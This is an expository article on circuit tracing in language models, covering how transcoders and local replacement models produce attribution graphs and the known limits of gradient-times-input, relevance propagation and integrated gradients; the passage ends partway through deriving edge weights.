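# Linear attribution in circuit-tracing graphs and its limits

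## What an attribution graph is and how it is built

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms a person can follow. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes represent parts of the model's internal state and whose edges are labeled with how much one part contributed to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the method its present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

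In these graphs, the edges into a node add up exactly to that node's input, a property that older attribution methods were meant to have but often lacked. Researchers achieve this by computing the edges in a substitute for the model, which they build separately for each prompt, and by holding some of the substitute's operations fixed. How much we can learn about the original model from these sums therefore depends on how researchers build the substitute.

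### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update at layer *l* and token position *t* as

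$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where *h* runs over the layer's attention heads. Both parts add their output to the running vector and overwrite nothing, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with one "unembedding" vector for each item in its vocabulary. The result is a score for each possible next token, its logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

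An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear step makes attribution difficult. With a linear function, the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects, so each source's share is well defined, but a nonlinear function doesn't automatically provide such a division. Transformers have a further nonlinearity in normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before it enters a layer.

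Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and each head has two separable parts. The QK ("query" and "key") part compares the current position with earlier ones to produce the attention pattern, a set of weights that determines where the head attends. The OV ("output" and "value") part applies a linear map to the vectors at the attended positions and adds the results, in proportion to the weights, to the residual stream at the current position. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the score behind an attention weight depends on a product of two residual streams, whereas the OV part is linear once the pattern is given. Circuit tracing relies on this linearity by treating the attention pattern as a constant, which makes attention another linear step.

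### Features and transcoders

Most neurons make poor graph nodes because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second, smaller network to find better units. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which encodes a vector from one place in the model as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and many features respond to a single recognizable concept.

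An SAE describes a state of the model but not how the model computed it. To connect a feature found before an MLP with a feature found after it, a researcher still has to go through the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of the problem. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether on some prompts the Polish feature fires and the later one does not.

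A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE and a different training target. It reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row *i* of the first matrix is the encoder vector of feature *i*, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the residual stream. Column *i* of the second matrix is the feature's decoder vector, which the transcoder adds to the stream in proportion to that response. Training minimizes the squared difference between TC(*x*) and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the size of *z* that pushes most features to zero.

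Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder is itself a small MLP with a nonlinearity in the middle, so using one may seem only to move the problem. Their answer is sparsity. Because few features are active and each is (ideally) interpretable, the analysis can stop at the features and use them as nodes. The path from one active feature's decoder vector to the next one's encoder vector then involves only linear algebra. For two features at the same token position, the direct contribution through the residual stream, ignoring normalization, is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of the two vectors. The dot product is the same on every prompt.

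Changing the target does not seem to make features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and rated them without knowing which were which. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Samples of this size can support only the rough conclusion that the two kinds of features are about equally interpretable.

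A per-layer transcoder writes only to the MLP output of its own layer. If a concept persists through the network, each layer's transcoder tends to learn its own copy, and a graph fills up with near-duplicates. Ameisen and colleagues suggest one cause. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information if later layers are to read it, and a per-layer dictionary needs a new feature for each round of amplification. Their remedy is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads from the stream at one layer and writes, through a separate decoder vector each time, to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the predicted MLP output there,

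$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors of all layers, again with a sparsity penalty. The CLTs in *Circuit Tracing* had between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku, with on the order of a hundred active at each token position.

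Training all those decoder vectors takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features takes about 210 hours to train on an H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and that one with 5 million features takes about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally outperform per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 at roughly equal parameter counts, though not dramatically. Much of the work on open models uses per-layer transcoders, which need less compute, and the graph-building procedure is the same for both.

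### From the original model to its local replacement

With transcoders trained for every layer, a researcher can replace all the MLPs in the original model with the transcoders' predictions. The resulting replacement model runs on any prompt, computes its own attention patterns, and can give a different answer from the original. Errors build up because each transcoder after the first receives inputs that earlier transcoders have distorted, and it was not trained on such inputs. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's 50% of the time. Their test set excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, and including the easy tokens would presumably have raised the figure. Even so, a graph drawn from the replacement model would often explain an answer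 that the original did not give.

The graphs therefore come from a second construction, the local replacement model, which is specific to a single prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, spell out the procedure for per-layer transcoders, and it comes down to these steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and the output of every MLP.
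2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs.
3. At each layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the recorded MLP output, and add the difference back in as a constant vector.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values.

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model has the same activations and logits as the original model, because the constants from step 3 add back whatever the transcoders missed. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoders are accurate. Even transcoders that returned zero on every input would produce it, because the constants would then supply the entire MLP output. The constants and frozen values are specific to that prompt, so the match is not guaranteed on any other.

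Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from it. They add that the substitute can have the same activations as the original model but compute them by different mechanisms. They use experiments to measure mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the substitute responds to perturbations as the original does.

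After step 4, the only nonlinearities left are the features' activation thresholds. Everything between one feature's output and another feature's preactivation (its input before the threshold applies) is linear.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position. A feature that is active at two positions gives two nodes.
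- Error nodes, which hold the constant vectors of step 3. There is one for each token position and layer, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes them.
- Output nodes, which stand for the logits of likely next tokens. Hanna and Ameisen take as many tokens as they need to cover 95% of the model's predicted probability, up to a maximum of ten.

Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. No edge leads into an error node, because the transcoders don't show where that part of the MLP output came from. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times a fixed linear weight from source to target. It sums over all linear paths between them, both directly through the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads.

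A program computes the edges into a target node by working backward from it. If the target is a feature, the program places the feature's encoder vector at the point where the feature reads from the stream and propagates it back through the network as a gradient, which is blocked from passing through the frozen parts and the MLPs. At each earlier node, it takes the dot product of the gradient with what that node wrote to the stream. One backward pass yields all the edges into one target, so the compute needed grows with the number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen report times from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

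The raw graph is too large to read, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. They then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes".

### An example: completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with a prompt about a made-up organization, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model continued with "DAG)". "DAG" is a single token, so the model had to choose all three letters in one step. The graph shows how the model produced the logit for that token.

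The words of the prompt are at the bottom of the graph. Three different features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in a different context or capitalization. The difference hardly matters here because all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, and the authors put them in one supernode. The "Digital" features promote features labeled "say D_", which favor outputs that start with D. The "Analytics" features promote "say \_A", and "Group" has a similar path for G. These paths continue through combined features such as "say DA\_" to "say DAG", which raises the output logit. For "Analytics", these intermediate groups are in layer 13 and above. Features for being inside an acronym, and for following an N at the start of one, also have positive edges to the logit. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output, which represents the part of its effect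 that attention heads carry there without passing through another MLP.

"National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model must have taken into account the N that was already there. The authors hypothesize that the word mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because attention patterns are frozen.

They also tested the diagram on the original model, with attention patterns held fixed. Flipping the sign of either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features changed the activity of the "say DA\_" group, as expected from the edges.

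The edge weights are computed and are exact for the local replacement model. The labels, the groupings and the resulting account of an acronym built letter by letter are the researchers' interpretation of the graph, and exact weights are not evidence that the labels are correct. The supernode "say D_" contains six features and "say \_A" only one, and the researchers found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

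### Where the method came from and where it has gone

Two groups independently developed the core of the method in 2024. Ge and colleagues, working on GPT-2 Small, combined SAEs on the embeddings and attention outputs with transcoders for the MLPs, and scored each node by its activation times a gradient. They treated reconstruction errors as nodes without inputs, much as later graphs do, but removed them before analyzing a circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and traced contributions backward from a chosen feature, keeping only the largest at every step. Ameisen and colleagues credit both papers. Their additions include cross-layer features, pruning the graph as a whole, and keeping error nodes in the graph during analysis. A companion paper, also from March 2025, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

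Use of the technique soon spread beyond Anthropic. In May 2025 Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in the company's fellowship program, released an open-source library for computing the graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), they had already used it on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own implementations. Lindsey and colleagues count over 7,000 graphs that users generated on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts the tool. In one replication, researchers asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path through features for Texas to features that promote "Austin", and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

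The *circuit-tracer* library now has ready-made transcoders for Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters, Gemma-3 models up to 27 billion, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. Hanna and Ameisen used the Qwen set for what they call the largest feature-circuit study on open models to date. They found, for instance, that a feature for "accountant" helps the 14-billion-parameter model choose "an" over "a" before the noun appears. CLTs are less widely used. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) could cite only a handful of applications, which they attribute partly to the cost of training.

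Other groups have extended the method beyond plain text prediction. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B from image patches to words. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the local replacement model to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies transcoder circuits to cell biology. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the graphs to detect faulty reasoning steps by looking for structural traces that mark them. Such detection relies more on the edge values than an illustrative case study does.

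The fixed weight on an edge is a gradient, the rate at which the target's preactivation changes with the source's activation. Multiplying it by the source's activation gives the edge's value, so the same calculation is used as in gradient-times-input, an older method for explaining a neural network's output. That method has well-documented failures when applied to an ordinary network. Circuit tracing applies it to a network that researchers have made linear between features, with attention and normalization frozen and error terms added. Removing the nonlinearities may eliminate the old failures, or they may return through the parts of the computation that the substitute network freezes or leaves unexplained.

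## Completeness in gradient-times-input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients

Gradient-times-input is one of several attribution methods that researchers developed in the 2010s, mostly to explain image classifiers. Each method takes a network *F* and an input *x* with components $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and assigns each component a share of one output number. For an image, the components are pixels and the shares form a heatmap.

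### Three ways to divide an output

A linear function's output is easy to divide among its inputs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is about ten times larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. Multiplying each coefficient by the amount invested shows where the final capital came from. If the person invests 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second contributes 10,000, which reverses the ranking.

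Gradient-times-input applies the same multiplication to a network that isn't linear, with the gradient at *x* in place of the coefficients:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient-times-input as a first-order approximation of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero.

Completeness is the requirement that the shares add up to the quantity they divide. It usually refers to a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image:

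$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Gradient-times-input has an implicit baseline of zero. It is complete for linear functions and for networks that use only ReLUs and have no bias terms (the constants a layer adds to its weighted sums). For other networks, the shares may not add up to the right total.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes completeness as its starting point. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation law. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to *F*(*x*), and each layer passes its relevance back to the layer before it so that the total stays the same. Any rule that does so counts as LRP. Their basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it. If neuron *j* computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i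 w_{ij} + b_j$ and then applies a nonlinear function, input *i* receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j$$

The number ε is a small stabilizer, which keeps the fraction from growing without limit when $z_j$ is close to zero. With it, the formula is the epsilon rule, and the method is epsilon-LRP. Adding up the shares shows that conservation holds only approximately:

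$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\right)$$

Some relevance goes to the bias and some to the stabilizer, and none of that reaches the inputs.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which uses many gradients instead of one. It moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient on the way:

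$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Completeness then follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, provided that *F* is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet these conditions. In practice a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, so the total is only approximately exact. Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness as a check that the attributions account for the output reasonably comprehensively, which matters most when people use the score as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

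### Saturation and bias

Two functions of a single variable are enough to show how gradient-times-input fails.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays there (it saturates). The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient-times-input is $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though moving *x*, the only input, from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Integrated gradients attributes this full increase to *x*. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½ and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$.

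The other function is $y = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 3$, where the output is 2. The gradient is 1, so gradient-times-input gives 3, which exceeds the output by 1. This excess corresponds to the bias of −1, which *x* must offset before the ReLU's output rises above 0. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so integrated gradients gives $3 \times \frac{2}{3} = 2$.

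| | $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ | $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at *x* | 1 | 2 |
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at *x* | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0 | 3 |
| LRP, basic rule (ε = 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 1 | 2 |

In both cases the missing or surplus amount sits in the biases. A ReLU network is linear around any given input, apart from a constant, and that constant comes entirely from the biases. Treating each bias as one more source therefore makes the account balance exactly:

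$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial b_j}$$

For $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ this gives $3 - 1 = 2$. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ it gives $0 + 1 = 1$, where the 1 is the constant in front of the ReLU. This breakdown seems reasonable in the bias example. In the saturation example it is still misleading about why the output rose, because it assigns the whole output to a constant and nothing to the variable that caused the rise.

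### When relevance propagation reduces to gradient-times-input

The LRP row of the table matches the gradient-times-input row because the two methods are closely related. Ancona and colleagues proved that epsilon-LRP is gradient-times-input with one substitution. Wherever ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the slope of a nonlinearity, $f'(z)$, LRP multiplies by the ratio of the nonlinearity's output to its input, $f(z)/z$. The ratio appears because a neuron's relevance is proportional to its output $f(z)$, and the rule then divides by $z$.

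For a ReLU, slope and ratio are equal. Both are 1 when *z* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The two methods therefore give the same attributions under these conditions:

- Every nonlinearity is a ReLU. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, also allow max-pooling.
- The stabilizer ε is small enough to neglect.
- The denominator includes the bias, so that the bias takes its own share of the relevance.
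- The network doesn't multiply activations with each other.

*Not Just a Black Box* had already stated the equivalence for piecewise linear activations, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) says it holds up to a scaling factor. For sigmoid and softplus, which are nonzero at zero, the ratio $f(z)/z$ can become extremely large when *z* is small. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions with these activations. Transformers need further rules because attention multiplies activations and normalization divides by them.

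Because of this equivalence, epsilon-LRP has the same problems with saturation and bias as gradient-times-input on a ReLU network. Sundararajan and colleagues viewed LRP more favorably, grouping it with methods that avoid the saturation problem by taking one large step instead of an infinitesimal one. But when the bias is included in the denominator, the basic rule gives *x* a relevance of 0 in their example, because the ReLU outputs 0 and has no relevance to propagate.

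Bach and colleagues suggest that the bias's share can be returned to the inputs if necessary. One of their formulas for a linear classifier divides the bias evenly among all inputs. This restores the total, but it also assigns a portion to any input that has no effect on the output. The even split is a convention, since the network provides no basis for choosing it over another split.

Relevance absorbed by the stabilizer is harder to interpret, because ε isn't part of the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the value of ε is somewhat arbitrary and that it has the most effect where the denominator is small. Computing gradient-times-input directly avoids the fraction, so it needs no stabilizer. A stabilizer can also make the total correct by coincidence. If ε is set to 1 in the bias example, which is unrealistically large,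 *x* receives $\frac{3}{2+1} \times 2 = 2$, exactly the output, but only because the stabilizer absorbs as much relevance as the bias injects. Attribution graphs instead make the unexplained amount visible by assigning it to error nodes.

### Different allocations with the same total

Completeness is a single equation, and there is one unknown for every input. With two or more inputs, infinitely many allocations satisfy it.

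When Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, they noted that conservation neither determines a unique decomposition nor guarantees a meaningful one. They give an example of a clearly unsuitable rule that still conserves relevance, which divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Suppose one term contributes 5 and another −3, for an output of 2. The rule assigns them 1.25 and 0.75, which add up to 2, but the second term gets a positive share even though it lowered the output.

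Sundararajan and colleagues describe a case in which reasonable methods disagree. The function is $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path that integrated gradients uses, $x_1$ is the smaller input, so it receives the full 1 and $x_2$ receives 0. If the inputs are instead changed one at a time, the one changed last receives the full 1, because the output stays at 0 until both have moved. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, averages over the two orders and assigns ½ to each input. All of these allocations are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their method's answer to the even split, or the reverse, is "somewhat subjective".

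Other axioms can narrow the choice. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), methods that satisfy all the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness has the useful but limited role of giving an attribution's size and sign a definite meaning.

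The axiom of implementation invariance is awkward for circuit tracing. It requires that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical attributions, even if they compute those outputs differently. This makes sense when the only goal is to learn how the inputs affect the output. But an attribution graph is supposed to describe the intermediate steps, so networks that take different steps should have different graphs.

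"Correct" can also mean correct about the world rather than the network. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that integrated gradients, LRP and the Shapley-based method SHAP all assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but which a model may use to cancel noise in another variable. A doctor who read such an attribution as evidence about a disease would be misled. The attribution may still describe the model accurately, which is what attribution graphs are meant to do.

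### Relevance rules that lose the later layers

An attribution can also conserve relevance and depend hardly at all on the layers that made the decision. Sixt and colleagues showed this for a popular LRP variant, the z⁺ rule, which passes back only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0,\, x_i w_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, x_k w_{kj})}\; R_j$$

If the bias is counted as an input, the shares of each neuron's relevance sum to one, so the rule conserves relevance. The related methods Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation use the same rule.

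The z⁺ rule passes relevance back through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of an infinite sequence of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the sequence has a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector. Once the product is close to rank one, the relevance coming from the last layers can change the heatmap's overall scale but barely affects its pattern.

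Real networks have finitely many layers, so the proof doesn't show how far the collapse goes in practice. Experiments tested this on 200 images for each of three networks: the large image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, propagated these back, and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Even on the six-layer network, the z⁺ rule gave a median similarity above 0.999999. On VGG-16, its heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical.

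The theorem covers dense layers. For convolutions with 1×1 kernels, the collapse happens separately at each image location, and for larger overlapping kernels it is global but slower. The proof doesn't cover several other rules, including LRP variants that weight positive contributions more heavily than negative ones, and the evidence that they collapse is mostly experimental. Nearly all of them reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron with its value on a reference input, and the basic LRP rule. The basic rule equals gradient-times-input, so the calculation behind an attribution graph's edges avoids this collapse. Sixt and colleagues consider negative relevance crucial for preventing it, but negative relevance isn't enough by itself, since the LRP variant with the most commonly used weights (2 for positive contributions and 1 for negative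 ones) still collapsed.

Sixt and colleagues also ran an older test, which randomizes a network's weights from the last layer down and checks whether the heatmap changes. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes tests of this type, but its criticism doesn't apply to the theorem, which involves no randomization. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that many such heatmaps barely change when the weights do, but interprets them as representing the input information that the network used rather than scoring how much each input mattered.

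### What complete and linear methods can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a complete attribution helps someone predict how a model will respond to a change. For instance, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval.

The difficulty arises even with one input, where completeness fixes the attribution at $F(x) - F(x')$, which depends only on the function's values at those two points. Consider three functions that are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. The first is the saturating function from before, which is flat at $x = 2$. The second is $x/2$, which is rising there. The third rises to 2 at $x = 1$ and is falling at $x = 2$. With a baseline of 0, every complete method assigns the input $x = 2$ an attribution of 1 in all three cases, although a small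 increase in $x$ would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third.

Their theorem generalizes this to many inputs, under the following conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input's attribution is the one it would receive from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP qualify.
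- Inputs vary continuously around *x*, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighborhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behavior of interest near *x* with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, if a test uses only the attribution to distinguish any two behaviors near *x*, its rates of correct answers for the two behaviors add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof constructs, for any local behavior and any attribution value, a model that has both.

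This is a worst-case result because it requires a test to work for every model in the class, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for the simple models $ax^n - x$, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the attribution has the opposite sign to the true slope at $x = 1$ between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP stayed near chance in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images.

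They also prove that, for small enough changes to an input, the gradient perfectly detects whether the output is sensitive to that input, while complete and linear methods can still fail to do so. In the saturation example, the gradient of 0 doesn't account for the output's rise from 0 to 1, but it correctly shows that the output stays the same if *x* moves slightly away from 2.

For larger changes, they recommend querying the model directly. They calculate that for ten inputs and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations would detect sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time without false alarms.

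No formal rebuttal seems to have appeared. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, in effect offers a partial defense by arguing that failures arise when people use a method for a question it wasn't designed to answer. This is compatible with the theorem, but it means integrated gradients is suited to fewer questions than many of its users had assumed. Another response is to give up completeness and linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores that only rank a language model's components against each other. Adding the same constant to every score changes their sum but not their ranking, so the method isn't complete, and it isn't linear either. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but this doesn't show that its scores predict anything.

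Linear models are also exempt, because most attribution methods recover their behavior exactly. The replacement model behind an attribution graph is linear between features, but the original model isn't.

### Adding up and predicting change

Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-*n*. An attribution method has it if, for every set of *n* inputs, the sum of their attributions equals the drop in output when those inputs are set to zero. If *n* is the total number of inputs, this is completeness. Completeness therefore guarantees that the summed attributions predict the effect of setting all the inputs to zero at once, but not the effect of setting only some of them to zero.

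A two-input version of the saturation example shows that attributions can satisfy completeness and still mispredict the effect of removing one input. Let $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs equal to 1, so the output is 1. Removing both inputs lowers it to 0, but removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other is sufficient. Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input, which gives the correct total but is wrong by ½ for each single removal. Predicting the single removals correctly requires assigning 0 to each input, which gets the total wrong, so no pair of attributions can do both.

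Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they study satisfy sensitivity-*n* for every *n* only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case the methods all agree. In other cases, an attribution can still be approximately predictive. To measure how closely, they removed 100 random sets of inputs for each subset size and correlated the summed attributions with the actual change in output. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, the correlation was near its maximum for almost every size and every method, which suggests that the network added up the words' separate effects. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor even at predicting whether the output would rise or fall.

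In an attribution graph, too, whether the edge weights into a node add up to that node's input is a separate question from whether they predict what happens in the original model when someone changes one of the sources.

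## Why the edges into a node sum exactly to its input

The edges into a node sum exactly to its input because the local replacement model contains only linear steps between one feature's output and the next feature's input. This property, called completeness, is automatic for linear functions but hard to achieve for nonlinear ones. Following one contribution along the linear steps gives the formula for an edge.

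### From a decoder vector to an encoder vector

A source feature *s* in layer $\ell_s$ can have an edge to a target feature *t* in a later layer $\ell_t$, at the same token position or a later one. If the source belongs to a cross-layer transcoder and has activation $a_s$, it adds the vector $a_s\,\text{dec}_s^{\ell}$ to the MLP output of every layer $\ell$ from its own onward. The target reads the residual stream through its encoder vector, $\text{enc}_t$. The source's contribution therefore depends on how each of these added vectors changes before the target reads it.

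Ameisen and colleagues describe this with a Jacobian, which is a matrix of derivatives. The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the change in the stream where the target reads per unit of change in the stream just after layer $\ell$ at the source's position, with all MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen. The edge weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \text{enc}_t^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\; \text{dec}_s^{\ell}$$

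The sum stops before layer $\ell_t$ because the target reads its input before the source writes to that layer or any later one. For a per-layer transcoder feature, the sum has a single term.

The Jacobian $J_\ell$ comes from the original model. Derivatives don't flow through frozen MLP outputs, so $J_\ell$ is the same whether an MLP or a transcoder produced them. The transcoders supply the activation and the vectors at the two ends of the edge, and the original model's weights and attention patterns determine everything in between.

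Between the two ends lie the attention parts of $n = \ell_t - \ell$ layers. At each one, a contribution can stay in the residual stream unchanged or pass through an attention head. A path *p* is one sequence of such steps from the source's position to the target's, and the Jacobian is the sum over all paths:

$$J_\ell = \sum_{p}\; \pi_{p,n}\cdots \pi_{p,2}\,\pi_{p,1}, \qquad \pi_{p,i} = \begin{cases} I & \text{for a residual step} \\ \alpha\, W_{OV} & \text{for an attention step} \end{cases}$$

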